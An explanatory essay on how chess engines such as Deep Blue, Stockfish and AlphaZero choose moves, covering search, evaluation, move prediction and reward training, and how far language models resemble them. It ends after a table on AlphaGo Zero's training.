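# How chess engines choose moves, and how far language models resemble them

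## Two ways to choose a chess move: valuing moves and predicting them

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. The strongest engines estimate how well the game will turn out after each available move and play the move with the best estimate. They have long been stronger than any human player. A program can also predict what a human would play in the same position and play that move, so that it plays roughly as people do, including their mistakes.

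Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. They then usually train the models further with rewards, which are numbers that score what the model has written. Some chess engines also learn from rewards, so people use chess engines, a familiar example of machines that pick whatever leads to success, to explain what language models do. This comparison suggests that reward turns a language model into the same sort of machine. Chess is a good place to test that idea because programmers have built both programs that value moves and programs that predict them, and their wins are easy to count.

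### Positions, policies and values

A position is the state of the board and whose turn it is. The standard notation for positions, FEN, also records which castling moves remain legal, whether a pawn can capture en passant, and two move counters, but not the earlier moves of the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind study of chess-playing neural networks, that a program that reads only FEN therefore cannot tell when the same position has occurred three times, which makes the game a draw.

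A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available move in a position. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, allows a policy to be anything from a lookup table to a long calculation. Every chess player therefore has a policy, regardless of how the player arrives at a move.

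A reward is a number assigned to an outcome, in chess typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of a position is the expected result of the game from that position, and the action value of a move, written Q(s,a), is the expected result after playing move a in position s. Sutton and Barto define both relative to a policy, because the expected result depends on how play continues. In their tic-tac-toe example, a position that is lost against perfect play may still be worth entering against an opponent who sometimes blunders.

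The same example shows how a program can learn values without a teacher. It keeps a table with an estimate of the chance of winning from every position. Wins start at 1, losses and draws at 0, and all other positions at 0.5. After most moves, the program shifts the earlier position's value a fraction of the way towards the later one's. If that fraction is one tenth, a position valued at 0.5 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.55. Over many games, these updates carry the effects of wins and losses back to earlier positions.

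A program that has action values plays the move with the highest one. If it has only position values, it must try each legal move, value the resulting position, and choose the move whose position is worst for the opponent, who moves next. Search improves the estimate for each move before the program chooses, by looking further ahead to the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on.

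### Predicting moves and predicting words

Move prediction, which machine-learning researchers also call behavioural cloning, means training a network to name the move that a player made. It is a form of supervised learning, in which every training example includes the right answer. Here, the right answer is the move the player made.

Next-token prediction does the same for text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33% after the text "So long and thanks for". To write, the model picks one word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

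After a language model predicts how likely each next word is, a program still has to pick one. It can always take the most likely word, or it can sample, which means drawing a word at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin report that always taking the most likely word produces generic, repetitive text, while plain sampling produces too many odd words. Most systems therefore sample with a setting called temperature. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards words that were already likely, and near 0 the program almost always picks the most likely word.

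### One position, three moves

Suppose that in a certain position human players choose among three moves, A, B and C, as follows.

| Move | How often humans play it | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 48% |
| B | 30% | 55% |
| C | 10% | 41% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that there are no draws and that the winning percentages depend only on the moves. In real game records, they also depend on the players. If B is hard to find, the players who find it will tend to be strong ones who would have won more often anyway.

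A program that has learned the human frequencies exactly and always picks the most likely move plays A and wins 48% of its games. A program with the same knowledge that samples its moves plays A 60% of the time, B 30% and the third move 10%, and wins 0.6 × 48 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 41 = 49.4% on average. An evaluator that knows the winning percentages plays B and wins 55%. The first two programs already predict human play perfectly, so better prediction would not help them. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 reduces the second program's average to 49.2%, because it then plays A 78% of the time, and A wins less often than B.

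The evaluator's advantage depends on how accurate its estimates are. If it mistakenly valued A at 56% and got B right, it would play A. Predictors can also play well if they are trained on a strong player's moves. A predictor trained on a player who always finds B will play B too. Ruoss and colleagues trained one of their networks this way, on the moves preferred by Stockfish, one of the strongest engines.

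Training pushes a predictor towards the frequencies in its data because of how it measures error, usually with cross-entropy loss. For each example, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the answer that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a network that gives A, B and C their true frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.51 when the human played A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C, or 0.90 on average. A network that put 90% on B, the best move, and 5% on each of the others would average 2.13. Over many games, the true frequencies give the lowest average loss, and the calculation does not use the result of the game.

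*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a similar result for language. It shows that a model that minimises this loss generates text that is indistinguishable from its training data, even by tests that examine several tokens at a time. The proof uses the idea that any test that could tell the two apart would also reveal a way to lower the loss further. The result is idealised, and real models fall short of it, but it describes where prediction training leads on its own. In chess, it would lead to a program whose games look human, with the same kinds of errors that people make, about as often.

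### Centipawns and ratings

Engines usually report their evaluation of a position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so that +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Lichess, a free chess server, converts centipawns into a winning percentage with a curve based on real games:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An evaluation of 0 centipawns gives winning chances of 50%, +100 gives 59% and +300 gives 75%. The curve flattens towards both ends, which is Lichess's main reason for using it. A mistake that loses 300 centipawns in a level position cuts the winning chances from 50% to 25%. The same loss from +900 to +600 cuts them from 96% to 90%.

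Many level games end in draws, so the 50% at zero makes sense only if a draw counts as half a win. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess blog post that compares the formula with games between closely matched grandmasters, treats the percentage as an expected score. The conversion also depends on who is playing. Lichess used games among players rated 2300 as its benchmark. The Stockfish project's FAQ gives a different scale, based on games the engine played against itself, in which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means a draw almost every time. Losses are already rare at 0.00, so nearly all the games not won at +1.00 must be draws. That puts the expected score at +1.00 close to 75%, compared with 59% on the Lichess curve, because Stockfish keeps an advantage that a 2300-rated player often loses. The value of a position therefore depends on the players'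 policies, as in the textbook definition.

Playing strength is measured on a separate scale, the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. The table published by FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the stronger player an expected score of 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 92% for 400, again counting a draw as half. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls depending on how far the result differed from the expected score. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the same pool of players. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns that ratings from different servers cannot be compared directly, and Lichess calculates its ratings with a newer method called Glicko-2. Frequent draws also make rating differences smaller among the strongest players. Stockfish's developers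 give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing victory, although it corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points in FIDE's table.

### Three questions about any such system

People who compare chess engines with language models often treat three separate questions as one: what the system was trained on, what its output means, and what it computes when it chooses a move.

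In the DeepMind study, Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, had Stockfish label them, and trained networks of the same general design on three different targets: the value of the position, the action value of each legal move, and Stockfish's preferred move. They trained all three with cross-entropy loss. For the two kinds of value, they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained the network to predict the right bin, so a network can learn to evaluate positions or moves by a method that resembles word prediction.

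The outputs nevertheless mean different things. A figure of 60% from the move predictor is the probability that Stockfish would choose the move, while the same figure from the action-value network is an estimate of the chance of winning after playing it. The action-value network also has to run on each legal move, of which a typical position has about 30, while the move predictor runs once. None of the networks explicitly searches through replies and counter-replies, although Stockfish searched to produce every label they learned from. A system that learned from a searching engine therefore may not search when it plays. But a network trained only to predict may still work out some consequences of moves internally, and researchers have to examine its internal computations to find out.

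With language models, the confusion usually starts from a true statement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a large language model as "a machine that predicts the next token". This correctly describes the first stage of training and the form of the output, but not what happens inside the network between reading the text and producing the probabilities. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that if we can call a model "just" a token predictor, we might as well call it just a number cruncher, which is also true and explains even less. This argument shows that the description is incomplete, but it gives no evidence of planning or evaluation in any particular model.

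Training also no longer ends with the first stage. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages for current models: predicting web text, predicting good responses to instructions, training towards the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. In the last stage, the reward comes from checking the answer, much as a chess program's reward comes from the result of the game.

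Language models can be described in the terms used for chess programs. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats a language model as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and defines the aim of training as the highest expected total reward. Like a move predictor, the model gives each option a probability, and a separate step picks one. Reward training changes these probabilities so that they no longer estimate what a human writer would have put next, but it doesn't turn them into estimates of success. If a model gives one word 60% and another 30%, it may have learned that the first leads to better answers, or it may have kept the habits of its training text, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

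## Deep Blue and Stockfish: search with an evaluation function

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated moves with a calculation that people had designed almost entirely by hand. It looked ahead through billions of possible positions, scored the ones at the end of each line with a formula, and worked back from those scores to choose a move. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of its builders, attributes the victory mainly to fast search, extra depth in critical lines and a detailed formula. Stockfish, the strongest engine today, uses the same method but with a small neural network in place of the formula.

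### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A program cannot follow most games to the end, so it stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function to the positions it reaches. Suppose White has three moves, X, Y and Z, Black has three replies to each, and the program stops after Black's reply. The table gives the nine scores in centipawns, with positive numbers good for White.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Score of the move |
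|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +30 | +50 | +80 | +30 |
| Y | −20 | +90 | +200 | −20 |
| Z | +40 | +10 | +60 | +10 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest number, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest number among its replies. White therefore plays X, which has the highest of these lowest numbers. Programmers call this rule minimax. In a deeper tree, the program scores only the positions at the far end, then works back one move at a time, taking the highest number where White is to move and the lowest where Black is.

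Y has the best average, +90, and the best single outcome, and many human opponents might reply to it badly. Minimax ignores these advantages because it assumes that the opponent uses the same scores and always finds the best reply. Its result estimates value under one pair of policies, in which both sides play the best moves according to the program's scores. Deep Blue made a small exception for draws, using a table to raise or lower their score depending on the opponent and the state of the match.

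Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move but scores only six of the nine positions. The program scores all three replies to X and finds that X guarantees +30. The first reply to Y scores −20. Black can choose that reply, so Y is already worse than X, and the program skips the other two. The first reply to Z scores +40, so Z could still be better than X. The second scores +10, which rules Z out, and the program skips the third.

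How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it had looked at Black's best reply to Z first, it would have needed to score only five positions. If it had begun with Z and taken the replies to Y from right to left, it would have had to score all nine. The difference is greater in larger trees. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of four, perfect ordering reduces the number of final positions to score from 810,000 to about 1,800.

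Engines therefore try promising moves first. Deep Blue's chips began with captures, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, then tried the remaining moves, central ones first. Engines also search the same position repeatedly, one step deeper each time, which programmers call iterative deepening. The best move from one round is a good first guess for the next.

### How Deep Blue searched

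The 1997 version of Deep Blue was an IBM computer with 30 processors, which controlled 480 chips that the team had designed solely for chess. One processor searched the first few plies (a ply is a move by one side) and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few plies further. The chips continued from there, typically searching another four or five plies in the middlegame, and scored the final positions.

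Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the whole system averaged 126 million a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. Its highest sustained speed was 330 million a second. Much of this work was redundant. Alpha-beta can skip a branch only when it already has a score from another, so processors searching several branches at once examine many positions that a single processor would have skipped. Campbell and colleagues put the overall efficiency at roughly 8% in sharp positions and 12% in quiet ones, so the 480 chips did the useful work of about 40 to 60.

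In three minutes, Deep Blue could search every line to a depth of about 12 plies, or six moves by each player. Stopping all lines at the same depth would have caused blunders. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a defended pawn, the formula counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move. To prevent this, the chips continued with a quiescence search, which follows captures and certain checks until the position has settled.

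The processors also searched forcing lines much further than other lines. Strong players calculate forcing lines further than any search that treats all moves alike, as the team had seen when Mike Valvo beat Deep Thought, an earlier machine, in a correspondence match. Deep Blue's program treated a move as forced if it scored much better than all the alternatives. Forced moves earned credit, measured in quarters of a ply, and threats such as a threat of mate could earn more. A single forced reply changed little. When a side's credit passed two plies, the program converted the surplus into extra depth, so 2.5 plies of credit added one ply and 3.25 added two. It tracked credit separately for White and Black, and whenever one side used credit, the other lost the same amount. Without such limits, the extensions would have multiplied and the search would never have finished.

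The team tested a one-processor version of the machine on a position from the second game against Kasparov. In a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies, it followed some lines to an estimated 29 to 39 plies. Searching these lines more deeply reduced the depth everywhere else by about two plies, which the team accepted. Apart from alpha-beta, the program pruned very little, because the team wanted to guard against simple oversights and did not yet trust the more aggressive pruning methods of the time. They later wrote that such methods might have improved the search significantly.

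### Eight thousand features

At the end of each line, a chip added up points for the patterns it detected on the board. Put simply, the score of a position P was

score(P) = w₁f₁(P) + w₂f₂(P) + w₃f₃(P) + …

where each f records a feature of the position and each w is the weight, or number of points, that the feature carries. The chips could recognise about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others described pins, trapped pieces or the pawns that shelter a king.

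The entry for rooks shows how detailed the formula was. For each of the board's eight files, the chip checked whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, which of four kinds of obstacle the rook faced, whether the rook's own side had a pawn there, how many rooks stood in front of their own pawns, and how near the file was to the centre. There were 192 possible combinations of answers, and each colour had a table giving a value for each combination. A rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn earned about half the value of an open file, since the pawn might soon leave the file by capturing. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

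A rook on a file next to the enemy king earned a further bonus for king safety, and each table entry held one multiplier for when the players had castled on the same side and another for when they had castled on opposite sides. The chip reduced the king-safety part of the score as pieces left the board, because an exposed king matters less in an endgame. Deep Blue therefore tended to exchange pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's, without an explicit rule to do so. For positions with five or fewer pieces and pawns, and some with six, it could also consult databases that recorded whether a given side was lost, instead of estimating.

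Deep Blue's chips computed the evaluation formula in hardware, so extra features did not slow the search. In an ordinary program, a more accurate evaluation may slow the search so much that the program plays worse. But the team could not add features to finished chips, and the formula's 8,000 weights were hard to set well.

### Setting the weights by hand

The team wrote and tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu describes the approach as taking every evaluation term from chess books and adding terms for every known weakness of computers. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team judged its search good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation. They raised the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, partly in response to mistakes in the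 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

Two programs helped the team tune the evaluation. One adjusted selected weights step by step and flagged those that never settled on a value. The team took this as a sign that the features behind those weights needed more context, and redesigned several of them, including the ones for rooks on files. The other program adjusted the weights for the shelter of pawns around a king. Its results showed that the team had set these weights too low, so the team increased them before the 1997 match. The pawn-shelter tables held 768 of the 8,150 adjustable values in the evaluation, or about 9%.

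The second program used comparison training, which Tesauro had introduced for backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. Experts rarely assign numbers to positions, but each move they make shows that they preferred the resulting position to the alternatives. Tesauro gave a network pairs of positions, one chosen by the expert and one rejected, and trained it to pick the chosen one. The network had two matching halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number, so either half could serve as an evaluation function after training. On the broadest class of test positions, the new networks matched the expert's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier method that learned a score for each move.

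Comparison training thus uses the moves people choose to estimate how good positions are. The estimates depend on the experts having chosen well. The Deep Blue team had encountered this difficulty with Deep Thought. When it fitted Deep Thought's weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games in 1988, closer agreement with the grandmasters did not reliably produce stronger play.

When Deep Blue lost, people studied the game, decided what the machine had scored wrongly and changed its evaluation formula themselves. This was not reinforcement learning, in which the result of a game changes the program's own numbers, as in Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe example. The formula awarded points for features that its designers associated with winning, rather than estimating the chance of winning. Deep Blue therefore illustrates how a machine searches for the move with the highest score, but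 it shows little about what reward does to a system.

### The extended book

Deep Blue also made direct use of the moves that people play. Like most engines, it had an opening book, a list of prepared moves for the start of the game. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled the book by hand, and it covered only about 4,000 positions. The team could keep it small because Deep Blue also had an extended book, which summarised 700,000 games from a grandmaster database.

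For each position in the database, a formula gave every recorded move a bonus or a penalty. A move's bonus was larger if grandmasters had played it often, both in absolute terms and compared with the alternatives, if those players were strong, if the games were recent, and if the move had led to good results. An annotator's exclamation mark also raised the bonus, and a question mark lowered it. Deep Blue then searched as usual, with each move's bonus or penalty added to its score.

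In the example above, X scored +30 and Z scored +10. If Z had been the usual grandmaster choice and received a bonus of 25 centipawns, its total would have been +35, and Deep Blue would have played it. The bonus could reach half a pawn. When one move's bonus was far larger than the others', the program could play that move without searching.

The bonus combined how often grandmasters played a move, which is what a move predictor learns, with the results of those games, which are evidence about the move's value. Deep Blue therefore sometimes chose a move partly because grandmasters often played it, but the extended book could override the search only when the scores were close and the position was in the database.

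### Stockfish's search and neural evaluation

Stockfish is a free, volunteer-developed program that runs on ordinary processors. On the most powerful hardware it can search more than 500 million positions a second, according to Stockfish's announcement of version 18 in January 2026. It won the most recent completed season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April 2026, by beating a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 in the final. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23, and the title was its twelfth in a row. Version 19 followed in September, and Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. The engine's lead over people is now too large to measure, because a person would have to win or draw at least a few games to provide any data.

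Stockfish's search still rests on minimax and alpha-beta, but it discards far more than Deep Blue did. It drops moves that look poor, returns to some of them when it searches deeper, and examines others only to a shallow depth. According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 considered an average of about 1.5 moves per ply at high depths, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. At that rate, a search to depth 50 covers around 640 million positions, which the fastest machines can now examine in little more than a second. Unlike alpha-beta, this extra pruning does not guarantee the same answer as a full search, so the engine sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

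Until 2020, Stockfish used a handwritten formula like Deep Blue's. In August of that year its developers added an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, a type of network that programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had used first. In one test reported in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the new version won 24,193 of 60,000 games against the old one, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

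A network that has to score hundreds of millions of positions a second must be fast. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains how the early design achieved this. For each side, the network had 41,024 inputs, each representing a combination of the king's square with another piece's type and square. Each piece other than a king switched on one input, so at most 30 were on at once. The first layer added up the columns of weights for the active inputs, giving 256 numbers that described the position from that side's point of view. An ordinary move switches one input off and another on, so the program could subtract one column and add another instead of repeating the whole sum.

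This first step resembles Deep Blue's sum of weighted features, but training sets the weights, and further layers combine the sums in ways that addition alone cannot. People still choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added features for pairs of pawns. One evaluation takes less than a millionth of a second on an ordinary processor. Graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, would not help, because they work best on many positions at once, while in alpha-beta the score of one position often determines which position is examined next.

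The developers kept the old formula for some time, mainly for positions where one side was far ahead. By 2023 it made up about a quarter of the program's code. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that removing it weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo points.

### What the network learns from

Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth, and the first networks learned to predict the resulting scores without searching. Each evaluation during a game therefore approximated the result of a short search, and the engine's actual search built on these evaluations.

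Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) reported that the latest Stockfish network had been trained on data from Leela, a rival engine that learned to estimate its winning chances by playing against itself. Stockfish's developers have relied on Leela ever since. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network to make the scores consistent.

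The training compares expected results instead of raw scores. A formula converts both the network's score and the label's score into a number between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, and the training reduces the gap between them. The target can also include the result of the game from which the position came:

target = λ × (expected result according to the label) + (1 − λ) × (actual result)

If λ is 0.75 and the label gives White an expected result of 0.6, the target for a position from a game White won is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70. The network learns only from the labels when λ is 1 and only from game results when λ is 0.

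This is supervised learning, since every position comes with a target and the network chooses no moves while it trains. Game results still influence the network, both through any weight they have in the target and through Leela, which learned its evaluations from the results of its own games. Developers also run very large numbers of games to test whether proposed changes make Stockfish stronger. Game results therefore shape Stockfish much more systematically than they shaped Deep Blue, even though its network is not trained by reinforcement learning.

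### From scores to winning chances

The neural network made the traditional unit misleading, because its scores depend much less on material than the old formula's did. Stockfish 15.1, released in 2022, therefore switched to the scale described earlier, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning. To convert the network's internal score to this scale, the developers fit a curve to the engine's games against itself.

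They have to repeat the fit as the engine changes. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, used about 2 million games between versions of nearly equal strength. For positions with about three-quarters of the material still on the board, the fitted curve is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp((304 − v) / 61))

where v is the internal score. An internal score of 304 gives a 50% chance of winning, and the program displays it as +1.00. At 0, each side wins only 0.7% of the time and the other 98.7% of games are draws. Half a point makes a great difference near the middle of the curve: the chance of winning is about 8% at +0.50 and 92% at +1.50.

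Before this update, Stockfish displayed an internal score of 385 as +1.00. A position shown as +0.78 in August 2026 therefore appeared as roughly +1.00 in September. The engine's moves did not change, because the update affected only the displayed numbers. Stockfish's search chooses moves by comparing internal scores, and the winning percentage is a translation of those scores for human readers.

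## AlphaZero: win estimates learned from self-play

Unlike Stockfish, AlphaZero estimates the expected result of the game directly and uses those estimates to choose its moves. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) introduced the program in 2017. AlphaZero learned to do this by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, starting from random moves. Of the famous engines, it comes closest to the popular picture of a machine that learns to win from reward, although reward affects its training less directly than that picture suggests.

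*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a match of 1,000 games in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the rest. AlphaZero's score was 57%, which is a lead of about 50 rating points in FIDE's table. Stockfish still used its handwritten formula then. It searched 60 million positions a second, and AlphaZero searched 60,000. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish cannot use, so the match compared complete systems rather than methods of choosing a move. But AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

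### One network with two outputs

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy, p, assigns a probability to each legal move. The value, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the expected result for the side to move, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of +0.10 therefore means an expected score of 55%.

The input covers the last eight positions, the castling rights, the number of times the position has occurred, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Unlike a program that reads only FEN, AlphaZero can therefore detect when a repetition is about to make the game a draw. The policy output has 4,672 entries, one for each combination of a starting square and one of 73 ways to move a piece. The program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

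DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, which its search used to work out what each move does and when a game is over. It provided no opening book, endgame databases or features such as open files or king safety. DeepMind's 2019 successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search did not need the rules.

### Choosing where to search

Deep Blue examined nearly every line to a fixed depth and searched forcing lines further. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one position at a time and mostly explores the moves that look best so far. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that estimated a position's value by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses its value output instead of random games.

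For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. P is the probability that the policy output gave the move, N is the number of times the search has gone through it, and Q is the average of the values found beyond it. The program then repeats a short routine called a simulation:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, then do the same in the next position, until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
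2. Run the network once on that position, add the position to the tree and store the policy's probabilities for its moves.
3. Carry the value back along the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. The sign changes at every step, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

U is a bonus for moves that the policy favours but the search has visited little:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

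The constant c determines how much the search explores. Suppose that, in the earlier position where people choose among moves A, B and C, the policy output matches the human frequencies and the values found so far match the winning percentages. On the scale from −1 to +1, winning chances of 48%, 55% and 41% become −0.04, +0.10 and −0.18. Suppose also that c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits, with 10 to A, 5 to B and 1 to C.

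| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

For B, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.30 × 4 / 6 = 0.30. B has the highest total, so the next simulation goes through B. If the averages stayed the same, B would receive the next four simulations and A the fifth, because each visit to B would lower B's bonus and slightly raise the bonuses of the other moves.

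AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. With these fixed averages, about 630 would go to B, 160 to A and about a dozen to C. The policy initially favoured A two to one, but the search reversed that preference because the values after B were better. In a real search the averages also change, since each new visit reaches a position further down the tree.

### Visits and averages

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which is not always the one with the highest average. Visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than averages are, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo. If the single visit to C had returned +0.50, C would have had the highest average based on one position. The search would then have gone back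 to C, and if the +0.50 was a mistake, its average would have fallen before C collected many visits. AlphaGo searched longer when the most visited move did not have the highest average.

Monte Carlo tree search chooses Black's replies by the same rule as White's moves, but from Black's side, so most visits go to Black's best reply. This largely prevents weaker replies from distorting the average. In the earlier minimax example, White's move Y averaged +90 centipawns over three replies, although Black could choose the one that scored −20. If that reply received 90% of the visits to Y and the others 5% each, the average would be −3.5, and it would approach −20 as the search went on.

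In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), a first account of AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that averaging also suits neural networks. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Minimax selects extreme scores, so it tends to carry the largest errors to the top of the tree, whereas errors in an average over many positions tend to cancel out. Stockfish has since combined alpha-beta with a neural network very successfully, so averaging may help but isn't necessary. Averaging also doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction, such as when a network overrates every position in a line.

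### The loss

AlphaZero began training with random weights. For every position in its games against itself, the program recorded the share of visits that the search had given each move, written π, and added the final result z, from −1 to +1, when the game was over. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + regularisation

where the sum runs over the moves a. Regularisation is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

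The first term trains the value. Suppose the network valued a position at +0.10. If the side to move won, the term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and if it lost, the term is (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21. One game is not enough to tell whether +0.10 was right. But if the side to move wins 55% of the games from such positions and loses the rest, a value of +0.10 gives the lowest average error.

The second term trains the policy. In the example, the policy gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the search gave them about 20%, 79% and 2% of its visits. The term comes to 1.08 and would drop to 0.58 if the policy matched the search exactly. If the next search started from that policy and found the same values, it would give B about 94% of the visits. Repeating the cycle moves the policy further towards the moves with the best values, while new games correct those values.

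During training, AlphaZero chose each move at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited that move, so that its games would differ. It also added noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search, which gave the search some chance of trying any move. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, and the whole run took nine hours.

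### Predicting the search's moves

The policy term is the same cross-entropy loss that programmers use to train language models and predictors of human moves. Those networks learn to predict human choices, while AlphaZero's policy output learns to predict the moves that AlphaZero's own search preferred.

Human game records stay the same however well a network learns them. AlphaZero's targets come from a search of 800 simulations that uses the network and usually finds better moves than the network does on its own. When the network improves, the search improves too, and so do the next targets.

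The result of the game trains the value output and does not appear in the policy term. The value output affects which moves the search visits, and those visits become the policy's targets. A win therefore does not directly make the moves that led to it more likely.

AlphaGo's developers had used reward more directly. They first trained a policy on human moves, changing its weights in the direction that raised log p(a), the logarithm of the probability of the move the human played. They then had the policy play against earlier versions of itself and made the same kind of change, multiplied by the result:

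- imitation: change in weights ∝ gradient of log p(a)
- reward: change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a)

Because z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training made all the policy's moves in a won game more likely and all its moves in a lost game less likely, regardless of their quality. Good moves became more likely relative to bad ones only over many games. AlphaZero's search compares the moves available in a single position, so a good move can become more likely even in a lost game.

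### Which policy guided AlphaGo's search better

DeepMind developed these methods on Go, in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. AlphaGo's first policy learned from about 30 million positions in games on an online server and predicted the human move 57% of the time. The reward-trained policy started as a copy of the first and won more than 80% of the games against it when neither used search.

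The human-trained policy nevertheless worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people spread their choices over several promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. They did not test this explanation, but the formula for U shows how it could work. If the policy in the three-move example had given A 98% and B only 1%, the totals after the same 16 visits would have been 0.49 for A and 0.11 for B, and the search would have kept examining A. A stronger policy can therefore be a worse guide for a search if it gives the alternatives too little probability.

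Reward training also improved AlphaGo's value network. The team trained this network on the results of games that the reward-trained policy played against itself, and it worked better in the search than a value network based on the policy trained on human games. Each of its 30 million training positions came from a different game, because an earlier value network trained on complete human games had memorised the results. That network's average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones.

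The policy's speed also mattered. The most accurate version of the human-trained policy averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It beat AlphaGo's standard policy in 69% of games without search. When both used AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, because each of its predictions took 55 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the standard policy.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both versions learned from human games and from reward.

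### Learning from people and learning from search

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) compared self-play with training on human games, mostly by amateurs. They trained two networks of the same design for three days, one on each kind of game, and tested both on professional games that neither had seen.

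| Network | Professional moves predicted | Squared error on game results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

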